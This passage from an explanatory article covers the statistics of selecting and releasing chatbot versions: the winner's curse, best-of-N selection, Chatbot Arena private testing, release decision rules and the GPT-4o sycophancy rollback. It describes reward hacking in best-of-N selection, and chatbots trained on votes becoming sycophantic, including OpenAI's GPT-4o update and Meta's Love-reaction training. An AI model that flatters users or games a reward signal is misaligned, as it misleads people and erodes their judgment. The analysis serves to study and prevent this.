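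A service that has settled on a winner also needs to keep running some duels to notice a change in users' preferences. If it has 10,000 users a day and shows 1% of them both A and B, it collects up to 100 votes a day. While users prefer A by 60% to 40%, these duels add about 5 units of regret a day. If that preference reverses and the service keeps serving A, its regret rises to about 1,000 units a day. If all the users shown both outputs voted promptly, the service would detect the reversal within a day or two. If only a tenth of them voted, detection would take a couple of weeks, and waiting for hindsight judgments would delay it further.

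## Correcting a winner's score for having been picked

Suppose a developer tests ten new versions of a chatbot against the current one, with 400 duels each, and every new version is exactly as good as the old one. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the highest of the ten will average about 53.8%. There is also a 22% chance that at least one version will have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%. Even if every vote is honest and independent, the winner will look better than it is because the developer picked the version with the luckiest votes. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

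### How large the bias is

Write a candidate's score as S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is noise. Suppose that both follow normal distributions, with a standard deviation of τ for quality and σ for noise, and measure everything relative to the average candidate. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). If c(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's expected score is

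$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] = c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

A high score is partly quality and partly luck, in proportion to their variances, so the expected quality of a candidate with score S is S × τ²/(τ² + σ²). The winner's expected quality is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}] = c_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

For 16 candidates, c(N) is about 1.77. If τ and σ are both 1, the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, but its expected quality is 1.25, so half of the expected score is luck.

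Picking the candidate with the highest score is still the right choice here. Its expected quality is 1.25, compared with 0 for a candidate chosen at random and 1.77 for the candidate that is truly best. But telling users or a manager that the new version is 2.50 better than average would overstate its expected quality by 1.25. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the noise, which would raise the winner's expected quality to 1.58 and reduce the overstatement to 0.39.

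### Picking one response from many

Developers often use the same procedure within a single conversation. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, a reward model trained on earlier votes scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Nobody has voted on these responses, so the noise in their scores is the reward model's error, which doesn't shrink as more users arrive.

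If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, generating more responses always improves the winner on average, although its score overstates its quality by more and more. Real reward models can have worse errors. Suppose one response in 100 has a feature the reward model badly overrates, such as an impressive layout around a wrong answer. Such a response outscores every ordinary one, but its true quality is −1.

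| Responses generated | True quality, normal errors only | Chance of at least one overrated response | True quality with overrated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | 0.40 |
| 512 | 2.15 | 99% | −0.98 |

Choosing from 4 or 16 responses mostly gets the developer a better response. A set of 512 almost certainly includes one that the reward model overrates, and the model will pick it.

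If a reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, its highest-scoring response is on average at least as good as a random one, however large the errors are. Very large errors can bring the result back towards the average, but if the result is below average, the reward model tends to give its highest scores to poor responses.

Gao and colleagues reported this kind of rise and fall in 2023, and more recent work has tried to describe when it happens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. When quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the point where it starts to fall the hacking threshold, which is at about 15 responses in the example above.

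The reward model's scores can't be used to find this threshold because they keep rising as N grows. A developer could instead have users vote between, for example, the model's top pick from 16 responses and its top pick from 64 responses to the same prompt, and stop increasing N when users no longer prefer the picks from the larger set.

### Cautious selection rules

Selecting less strictly can limit the damage. A soft version of best-of-N picks a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. In the example, picking at random from the top 16 of 64 responses reduces the chance of showing an overrated one from 47% to 4%. True quality rises from 0.40 to 0.81, which is still slightly worse than taking the best of 16.

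Another approach is to distrust the score of any response unlike those the reward model usually sees. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error tends to be large for unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of it from the score:

$$\text{cautious score} = \text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}.$$

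They tested this with a small Llama model on three sets of questions with known correct answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains a mixture of reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
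| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Selection bias makes the peaks slightly too high here too, because each is the best of several noisy measurements. But the bias is too small to explain the drops on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard.

In the last row, the researchers ignored the reward model and picked the most typical response. On all three sets, this worked better than using the reward model alone, and on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard it also worked better than combining the two. The penalty clearly helped, but perhaps partly because this reward model scored answers to these questions poorly. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K responses, so its success on the other two sets is encouraging. None of the tests used human preferences, and unusual answers may win more often under human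 voting than in mathematics.

Yu and colleagues also proved that their rule beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows with √(log N), but the proof covers a simplified setting with linear rewards, and they acknowledge that its assumptions are strong. An earlier rule keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the model's usual output. It has strong guarantees, but Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

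Their own penalty has a similar weakness, because an excellent response can also be unusual. The penalty is also unlikely to catch common flaws. If a reward model overrates long answers and a third of typical answers are long, the network will have been trained on many long answers, so the penalty on them will probably be small. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to balance optimistic and pessimistic selection, which makes sense because the right amount of caution depends on how the reward model fails.

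### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Best-of-N selection can also apply to whole models. A company can test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and release the one that scores best. The practice is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought the practice to wide attention in April 2025. Between January and March of that year, the researchers collected 5,864 duels from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own test systems, for example, answered that they were ChatGPT. According to the paper's conference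 abstract, the provider with 27 variants then released one model publicly, and it ranked second.

The paper argues that this kind of testing inflates scores. In its main simulation, the best of ten variants scored about 100 points higher than a single variant would have. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes on each. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

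We can check the figures. An Arena score is a Bradley–Terry score multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174. For evenly matched models, its standard error after n votes is

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\times\frac{2}{\sqrt n} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt n}.$$

If all the variants are identical, the best one's expected gain is this standard error multiplied by c(N).

| Identical variants | Votes on each | Standard error | Expected gain for the best |
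|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 27 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 42 | 54 | 100 |

LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table. The best score among 50 variants varies by about 3 points between simulations, and ties make real votes less noisy than the formula assumes. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case because it multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), an approximation that is about a quarter too high for 50 variants.

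LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes the disputed claim as a 100-point gain from 20 variants. If those variants were identical, noise would produce a gain that large only if each had received about 42 votes. Scores based on 3,000 votes are far less noisy than that.

The paper's simulation drew the variants' true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and took the highest, without including any votes. The gain therefore depended entirely on how much the researchers let the variants differ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. The appendix mentions a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies about 27, so the two figures can't come from the same simulation.

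LMArena is therefore right that noise alone can't produce a gain close to 100 points under the conditions it describes. A 14-point gain corresponds to winning 52% of duels instead of 50%, which is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

### The test with identical models

The researchers also tried this on the real site, submitting the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling LMArena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

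LMArena replied that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which were ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower. These intervals imply that the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 17 points, which is as large as the difference. With this much noise, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, so the observed difference is unsurprising.

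That doesn't refute the paper's point. If a company submits two identical models and publishes the better score, ordinary noise gives it an advantage, here an expected gain of about 7 points. Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the paper's claim in their later conference slides. They are right that the gain exists, even though the two scores don't show any difference between the models, as LMArena says.

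The intervals also suggest that the bias can be larger than LMArena's simulation implies. We would expect margins this wide from roughly 600 to 1,200 votes between evenly matched models, but *Feedback on Figure 7* treats 3,000 votes as a minimum. With a standard error of 12 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would gain about 24 points. A model with only Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes could have a bias nearly as large.

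### When the variants really differ

Companies rarely test identical models. Their variants may differ in training data or settings, so choosing among them can find a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a resulting bias of about 56 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

The formulas above give a smaller total, with the winner expected to score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points are real improvement and about 4 are luck. This overstatement is smaller than the 14 points for identical variants because real differences now mostly determine which variant wins.

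The paper treats the whole gain as bias. Its proof shows that the highest of several varying scores is higher on average than a typical score, but this would be true even if every score were perfectly accurate. *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same objection, and adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model.

The paper's argument about fairness is stronger. Suppose company A's variants average 1,190 and company B's average 1,200, both with a spread of 20 points. If A tests ten variants and B submits one at random, A's chosen model will have an expected true score of about 1,219. Its higher rank will be justified, but a reader who concludes that A generally trains better models will be wrong. LMArena says any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, but a small company may not have ten.

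A real gain on Arena may also fail to carry over to other uses. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta listed there was experimental. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that this version was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that people could download. More votes on the experimental version would have measured its score more precisely, but would not have measured how well the downloadable version performed.

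*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested a related risk by training three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on Arena prompts. The version with 70% Arena data in its training examples won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 65.9%, compared with 66.5% for the version without Arena data. LMArena objects that the comparison used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much the model would gain with real voters. The experiment still shows that training on Arena data can improve results on Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge.

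### Fresh votes

The simplest correction is to collect new votes on the winner and calculate its score from those alone. Luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones. In the opening example, choosing among the ten versions took 4,000 duels. Another 1,600 duels between the winner and the current version would estimate the winner's win rate without selection bias, with a standard error of 1.25 percentage points. The number of new duels needed doesn't rise with the number of candidates, because only the winner needs new votes.

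However, the developer has to accept the new result. If they test the runner-up whenever the winner scores poorly, and report the first good result, they are selecting on luck again.

Adding the new votes to the old ones works much less well. LMArena argues that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because the site keeps collecting votes. If the old votes stay in the total, the remaining bias is

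$$\text{original bias}\times\frac{\text{old votes}}{\text{old votes}+\text{fresh votes}}.$$

For the best of 50 identical variants, the bias is 14 points after 3,000 votes. Another 2,000 votes reduce it to about 9, and getting it below 1 point would take nearly 40,000 more. The bias approaches zero too slowly to help people who read the leaderboard in the first weeks after a release. Using only the 2,000 new votes would remove the bias at once, but the score would then have a standard error of about 8 points.

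In its reply, LMArena promised that if a model's developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy LMArena published in September 2025 applies more broadly, to any model first tested anonymously, but doesn't specify a number of votes. LMArena marks such a model's score as "preliminary" until it has "enough fresh votes". The label appeared on the leaderboard that month, according to LMArena's changelog.

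The policy doesn't specify whether the final score excludes the earlier votes. Arena has sometimes counted only votes from a limited period. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using votes cast since the start of that month. Arena gave no reason in the changelog, so the change may have been unrelated to selection bias.

By April 2026, Arena also required companies whose models appear on the site shortly before their official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. This addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, but not the advantage from testing many variants.

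### Shrinking the scores

When there is no time for fresh votes, the developer can correct the scores already collected by pulling each one towards the average. With μ as the average score and σ(i) as the standard error for candidate i, the corrected score is

$$\hat Q_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(S_i-\mu).$$

This correction, called shrinkage, halves each candidate's distance from the average if the noise is as large as the real differences, so the score of 2.50 in the first example becomes 1.25. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. If μ, τ and the noise are right, and quality is normally distributed, the corrected score is accurate on average for every candidate with that score, including the one the developer picks.

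Shrinkage can also change which candidate wins. Suppose true win rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A has won 58% of 100 votes, and B has won 56% of 1,600. The corrected rates are about 52% for A and 55% for B, so B is the better choice. Shrinkage doesn't change the order if every candidate has the same number of votes.

The main difficulty is estimating τ, because some of the variation in observed scores is noise. Suppose the observed win rates of ten versions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each has a standard error of 2.5. Subtracting the variances gives τ² = 9 − 6.25 = 2.75, so the developer should keep 2.75/9, or about 31%, of each version's distance from the average. If the average is 50%, a winner at 55% would shrink to about 51.5%. However, with only ten versions, the right percentage to keep could plausibly be anywhere from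 zero to about 80%. Results from earlier rounds of testing would help narrow that range.

The formula also assumes that nothing sets one candidate apart in advance. If nine versions differ only slightly in wording and the tenth is a newly trained model, shrinking them all towards the same average could hide a real improvement.

### Disclosing how many were tried

People outside the company can't make these corrections without knowing what it tested. The number of variants alone gives a useful limit on how much luck raises the winner's score. If a model is the best of 27, each with 3,000 votes, luck adds at most about 13 points on average, however much the variants really differ. With all 27 scores, a reader could estimate those real differences and apply shrinkage. The count only needs to include variants that received votes on Arena, because rejecting a version based on the company's own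 tests doesn't select for luck in Arena's votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every private score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. With that limit, the best of three identical models would still gain about 5 points by chance at 3,000 votes. But a company could test three, withdraw them and test three more, so the limit would need to cover the total number tested before a release. The limit would also stop some companies from finding their best model.

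Publishing the scores wouldn't have that drawback, though companies might become less willing to test unfinished models. Arena's current policy does neither. It still lets companies test and withdraw multiple variants, sets no fixed limit on the number, and doesn't require anyone to disclose how many they tried.

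## Deciding whether to release

After correcting the winner's score, a developer still has to decide whether to ship the new version (A), keep the current version (B), or test further. The decision depends on the possible gains and losses and how likely each is.

### Weighing gains against losses

Suppose A has won 530 of 1,000 independent votes against B. Before the test, the developer expected A to be about as good as B, with a prior for its win rate centred on 50% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The votes have a standard error of 1.58 points. The shrinkage formula from the previous section gives a posterior mean of

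$$50 + \frac{2^2}{2^2+1.58^2}\times 3 \approx 51.8\%.$$

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so there is a 93% chance that A is better. This assumes one vote per person. If 100 people had cast ten votes each, with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the chance would be only 75%.

If releasing A costs nothing and only the win rate matters, the developer should release it. The expected gain is 1.85 points per user, or 18,500 units of regret avoided over a million users. There is a 7% chance that A is worse, but it would probably be only slightly worse, so this possibility reduces the expected gain by only 0.037 points.

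Most releases have other costs and effects. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes a framework that compares the expected loss from launching with that from rolling back. It includes the cost of each action and combines several measures, weighted by the business's priorities. Suppose A also takes a second longer to answer, and the developer considers that delay as bad as losing 2 points of win rate. A is then not worth releasing, even though it would probably win more votes.

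### A fault that voters like

The new version may also have a fault that the votes don't reveal, such as giving dangerous advice on rare topics. Let q be the probability of a fault, G the gain if there is none and L the net loss if there is one. Releasing A pays on average when

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the loss is 20 times the gain, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the example, where the gain is 1.85 points per user, that is a loss of 37 points. Even if unlimited votes confirmed that A wins 53% of duels, the gain would rise only to 3 points, which would raise the limit to 7.5% for the same loss.

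Votes can also reward faults such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one using hypothetical situations and the other live conversations. People rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers in both studies, a statistically significant difference in each. The paper also found that sycophantic answers could harm people's judgment. Because people rated answers instead of voting between two, the 9% doesn't translate directly into a win rate, but it is good evidence that a flattering version would have an advantage.

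A good result can then be a warning. Suppose 3% of new versions are seriously sycophantic. Their win rates average 53%, while those of sound versions average 50%, and both kinds vary by 2 points. With sampling error included, the observed win rate varies by about 2.55 points around either average. A result of 53% is therefore

$$e^{\,3^2/(2\times 2.55^2)} \approx 2$$

times as likely from a sycophantic version as from a sound one. The chance that A has the fault rises from 3% to 5.8%, which is above the 4.8% limit.

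A larger lead would weaken the case for release. If A had won 56% of the votes, the expected gain would double to 3.7 points and the limit would rise to about 9%, but the chance of a fault would be 20%. These figures depend on the assumed averages, which a developer could estimate from earlier versions. A much better result than usual is a reason to find out why people liked the new version before releasing it.

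### What further testing is worth

More testing has value only if it might change the decision. Ignore the fault for now, and suppose the developer could collect another 1,000 votes. These would typically move the posterior mean by r = 0.77 points. To make the developer keep B, they would have to lower it by more than the current expected gain, m = 1.85, which has a probability of about 0.8%. The expected improvement from being able to change the decision is

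$$r\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{r}\right) - \frac{m}{r}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{r}\right)\right] \approx 0.002 \text{ points},$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Over a million users, that is worth about 20 units. Keeping B for just 1,100 more users would cost as much, so the developer should stop collecting votes and ship.

A test for the fault is far more valuable. Suppose the chance of sycophancy is 5.8%, as above, so the developer would keep B without a test. Suppose also that the test catches 90% of sycophantic versions but wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If A passes, the chance of a fault falls to 0.7% and the developer can release it. Averaged over both results, the test is worth about 1.35 points per user, or 13,500 units over a million users. Further testing should therefore measure whatever could change the decision, which may not involve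 votes.

### Small rollouts and reversals

Developers can also learn about faults by releasing a version to a few users first. Suppose A would otherwise serve everyone for a year, and a fault would do the same amount of harm each day. The developer gives A to 1% of users for a week, checks for faults and then either releases it to everyone or withdraws it. If the check catches 90% of faults and finds none in A, releasing it to everyone is worthwhile whenever the initial chance of a fault was below about 33%, compared with 4.8% without the check. The delay gives up only 1/52 of the gain.

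The benefit depends on how well the check detects faults. If it catches only half, the limit falls to about 9%. A week of good results could even be misleading if the developer only counts votes and users like the fault.

Some companies use formal rules to decide how quickly to expand a release. Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule, according to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), which proposes adjusting the schedule as results arrive. The developer sets a budget for total harm, and the method sizes each stage to limit the chance of exceeding it. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a similar method that expands the release as fast as a chosen level of risk allows, up to half of users. The final step to 100% depends on a separate calculation of statistical power.

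In the example, suppose the developer will accept at most a 1% chance of losing more than 1,000 units. Based on the votes alone, there is a 1% chance that A's true win rate is more than 1.03 points below 50%, so the first stage could include about 97,000 users. A 5.8% chance of a fault that causes a loss of 37 points per user lowers the limit to about 2,700, so a developer who relies only on the votes could expose far too many people to the fault.

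Being able to undo a release makes mistakes less harmful, since a fault that lasts three days does less damage than one that lasts a year. But withdrawing a version can't undo advice that someone has already followed. It also requires a good earlier version to return to.

How easily an update can be reversed may affect how often developers release updates. *Real Option AI* (2025), a theoretical study, models releases as a choice between small patches and larger jumps. It predicts frequent patches and long gaps between jumps, and argues that this matches how AI labs behave. The pattern could also have other explanations, such as the time it takes to train a large model.

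### Three ways to read the same result

Different decision rules can lead to different decisions from the same 530 votes out of 1,000, even when there is no hidden fault. The Bayesian calculation above combines the votes with a prior and gives A a positive expected gain, so under that rule A is released.

Minimax regret doesn't require a prior. For each decision rule, the developer finds the largest expected regret across all possible true differences between A and B, then chooses the rule for which this is smallest. According to *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024), when the developer must choose at once, that rule is to choose the new version whenever its estimated advantage is above zero. This criterion counts a mistaken release and a mistaken delay equally, so it gives no reason to favour B.

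A significance test instead limits the chance of declaring a difference when none exists. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if A and B are equally good. Here the two-sided p-value is about 0.058, so the usual 5% rule would keep B. A one-sided test, which counts only results that favour A, gives 0.029, so the same rule would ship A.

| Rule | Decision on 530 wins in 1,000 | What the developer has to choose |
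|---|---|---|
| Bayesian expected gain | Ship | A prior, and the gains and losses |
| Minimax regret, no further testing | Ship | The gains and losses |
| Two-sided significance test at 5% | Keep B | The permitted false-positive rate |
| One-sided significance test at 5% | Ship | The permitted false-positive rate |

Feit and Berman (2018) argue in *Test & Roll* that significance tests are a poor way to make this kind of decision. If A and B are equally good and switching between them has no downside, a mistaken choice does no harm, so there is little reason to guard against it. Significance tests also provide no rule for what to do when the result isn't significant.

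Over many tests, the 5% rule can forgo much of the possible gain. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) calculated that the best p-value threshold for one real programme of experiments was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulated example, using 0.05 could lose nearly 80% of the possible returns. The loss is this large when most improvements are too small for a single test to detect reliably, because the 5% rule then rejects most of them.

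The best argument for a strict threshold is that releases have costs. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) simulated a programme in which 70% of new versions had no effect. With no shipping cost, the lowest regret came from a rule that stops the test once the expected loss from a wrong choice is small. As the shipping cost rose, stricter rules did better because they released fewer useless changes. But a developer who knows the cost can subtract it from the expected gain instead. A strict threshold also gives poor protection against a fault that voters like, because the fault helps the model pass.

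A developer with many past tests could estimate the total gain each rule would have produced. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) proposes this for companies such as Netflix, which runs thousands of A/B tests a year, giving randomly chosen users the new version while the rest keep the old one. Adding up the winners' measured gains would overstate the total because of the selection bias described earlier, but the paper reports that an existing correction reduces this error by a large factor.

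### Significance as the price of another test

In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) extend the minimax-regret choice between A and B by letting the developer pay for a follow-up test before deciding. They prove that the best rule ships A if its estimated advantage is large enough, keeps B if A's estimated disadvantage is equally large, and tests further in between. The threshold, measured in standard errors, falls as the follow-up test becomes more expensive.

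This lets us calculate what follow-up cost would justify a conventional significance threshold. Requiring 1.96 standard errors is right only if the follow-up costs 0.15% of a standard error, assuming it is as precise as the original test, or 7% if it would reveal the exact answer. With 1,000 votes, 0.15% of a standard error is 0.0024 points, or 24 units over a million users. A developer who keeps testing until the result is significant therefore acts as if more votes cost almost nothing.

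Epanomeritakis and Viviano recommend reporting the A-value, which is the highest cost at which further testing is still worthwhile. In the example, A leads by 1.90 standard errors, just below 1.96, so the A-value is slightly above 24 units. The Bayesian calculation gave a value of about 20 for the same 1,000 votes. The two values won't always be this close, because the Bayesian value depends on the prior.

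If two results have the same p-value but one has twice the standard error, that one also has twice the A-value, because greater uncertainty allows a larger mistake. A developer with several possible updates and a limited testing budget can therefore test those with the highest A-value relative to the cost of testing. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied this method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes. For a $10 million programme, further research was worth about $3,500 in the median case but $310,000 on average, because a few uncertain programmes accounted for most of the value.

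Their model treats the cost of testing as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit users lose while they wait for a better version. That is reasonable when a test takes a week and the release will last for years, but less so for a chatbot that gets a new version every month.

Minimax regret also gives a cautious answer about the hidden fault if the developer can't estimate its probability. Suppose a share x of users gets A and the rest keep B. The regret is 37x points if A has the fault and 1.85(1 − x) points if it doesn't. The worst-case regret is smallest when these are equal, at x = 4.8%, which supports a small first rollout. But the answer stays the same whether experienced testers consider a fault very unlikely or almost certain.

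### How many users to test

A larger A/B test makes a wrong release less likely but gives more people the worse version during the test. Feit and Berman balance the two for a service with N users, where the developer tests each version on n of them and then gives the winner to everyone else. If s is the standard deviation of individual users' responses and σ is the prior standard deviation of each version's average, the best size is

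$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{N}{4}\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} + \left(\frac{3}{4}\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2} - \frac{3}{4}\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose about half of users say they are satisfied, and the prior standard deviation of the difference between versions is 2 points. The table compares this formula with a conventional test, which has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% level.

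| Total users | Best test size, per version | Conventional size, per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,060 | 39,200 (impossible) |
| 100,000 | 4,730 | 39,200 |
| 1 million | 16,800 | 39,200 |
| 10 million | 55,000 | 39,200 |

With a million users, the developer would release the worse version about 8.5% of the time, but mostly when the difference was too small to matter. In Feit and Berman's examples from website design, advertising and catalogues, the best tests were much smaller than conventional ones. The table shows that for a very large service, the best test can instead be larger than a conventional one, because even a tiny improvement benefits enough people to justify the extra testing.

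The formula requires a prior. In *How Much to Experiment?*, Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026) looked for limits that hold without one. Minimax regret didn't help, because the recommended experiment size depended heavily on the largest difference they allowed. In one example with 500 people, the recommended size fell from 100 to 24 when they raised that maximum from 1 to 10.

They did find that it is never worth testing on more than a third of the population. A small difference is the hardest to detect and so justifies the largest test. For a very small difference, the benefit of testing m people is roughly proportional to

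$$(N-m)\sqrt{m},$$

because N − m people receive the chosen version and the accuracy of the choice improves with the square root of m. This product is largest when m = N/3. For larger differences the best test is smaller. The result applies to two versions with a single decision at the end. With three or more versions, even slight differences in how much their results vary remove the limit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

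OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of votes leading a developer to the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

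OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though OpenAI says nobody specifically flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy.

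*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later newspaper investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that testers hadn't explicitly flagged the problem, although the discussion may have happened outside the formal tests.

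OpenAI chose to rely on the users' results. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised them extravagantly and endorsed poor ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

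Returning to an earlier version only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The hindsight experiments showed the same difference between immediate and later judgments. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain each update's known limitations. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought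 the biggest mistake was trusting the A/B tests over the testers.

### Applying the example to GPT-4o

OpenAI hasn't published its A/B results or the size of the losses it expected. The reconstruction below uses invented numbers and is not OpenAI's own method.

Suppose the update won 530 of 1,000 votes and a serious case of sycophancy would do harm equal to 20 times the expected gain. As before, the favourable votes raise the chance of sycophancy from 3% to 5.8%. Suppose also that testers say something feels off about 60% of sycophantic versions and 15% of sound ones. Their warning then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by four, which raises its chance to about 20%. Releasing the update would lose about 5.9 points per user on average. Even if the initial chance were 1%, the votes and the warning together would raise it to 7.5%, still above the 4.8% limit.

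OpenAI reversed the release within days, so the loss may have been much smaller than 20 times the gain. With a 20% chance of a fault, releasing the update would be worthwhile on average if the loss were less than about four times the gain. This is a reasonable argument for release if the fault only annoys people, but a weaker one if it encourages impulsive decisions or worsens a mental health crisis, because returning to the old version doesn't undo those effects. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's account, so even a few days could affect a great many people.

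The reply also leaves out the option of testing further. With a 20% chance of a fault, the sycophancy test described above would still be worth about 0.6 points per user. If the update passed, the chance of a fault would fall to 2.7%, which is low enough to justify releasing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so testing was feasible at the time.

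The weakest part of the reconstruction is the value given to the testers' warning. The warning would mean little if they said that something felt off about most versions. A developer can check how well such warnings predict problems by recording testers' opinions before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

### Decisions at Meta and Cursor

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's answer a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers received one, so the signal is much rarer than votes. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live A/B tests. The researchers suggest using this score to block releases that users would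 like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

The correlation came from versions that Meta hadn't trained directly to earn Love reactions. The researchers then trained two versions directly for that purpose and compared them with a baseline version in a live test, using at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Moderate version | Aggressive version |
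|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" (baseline 0.72%) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

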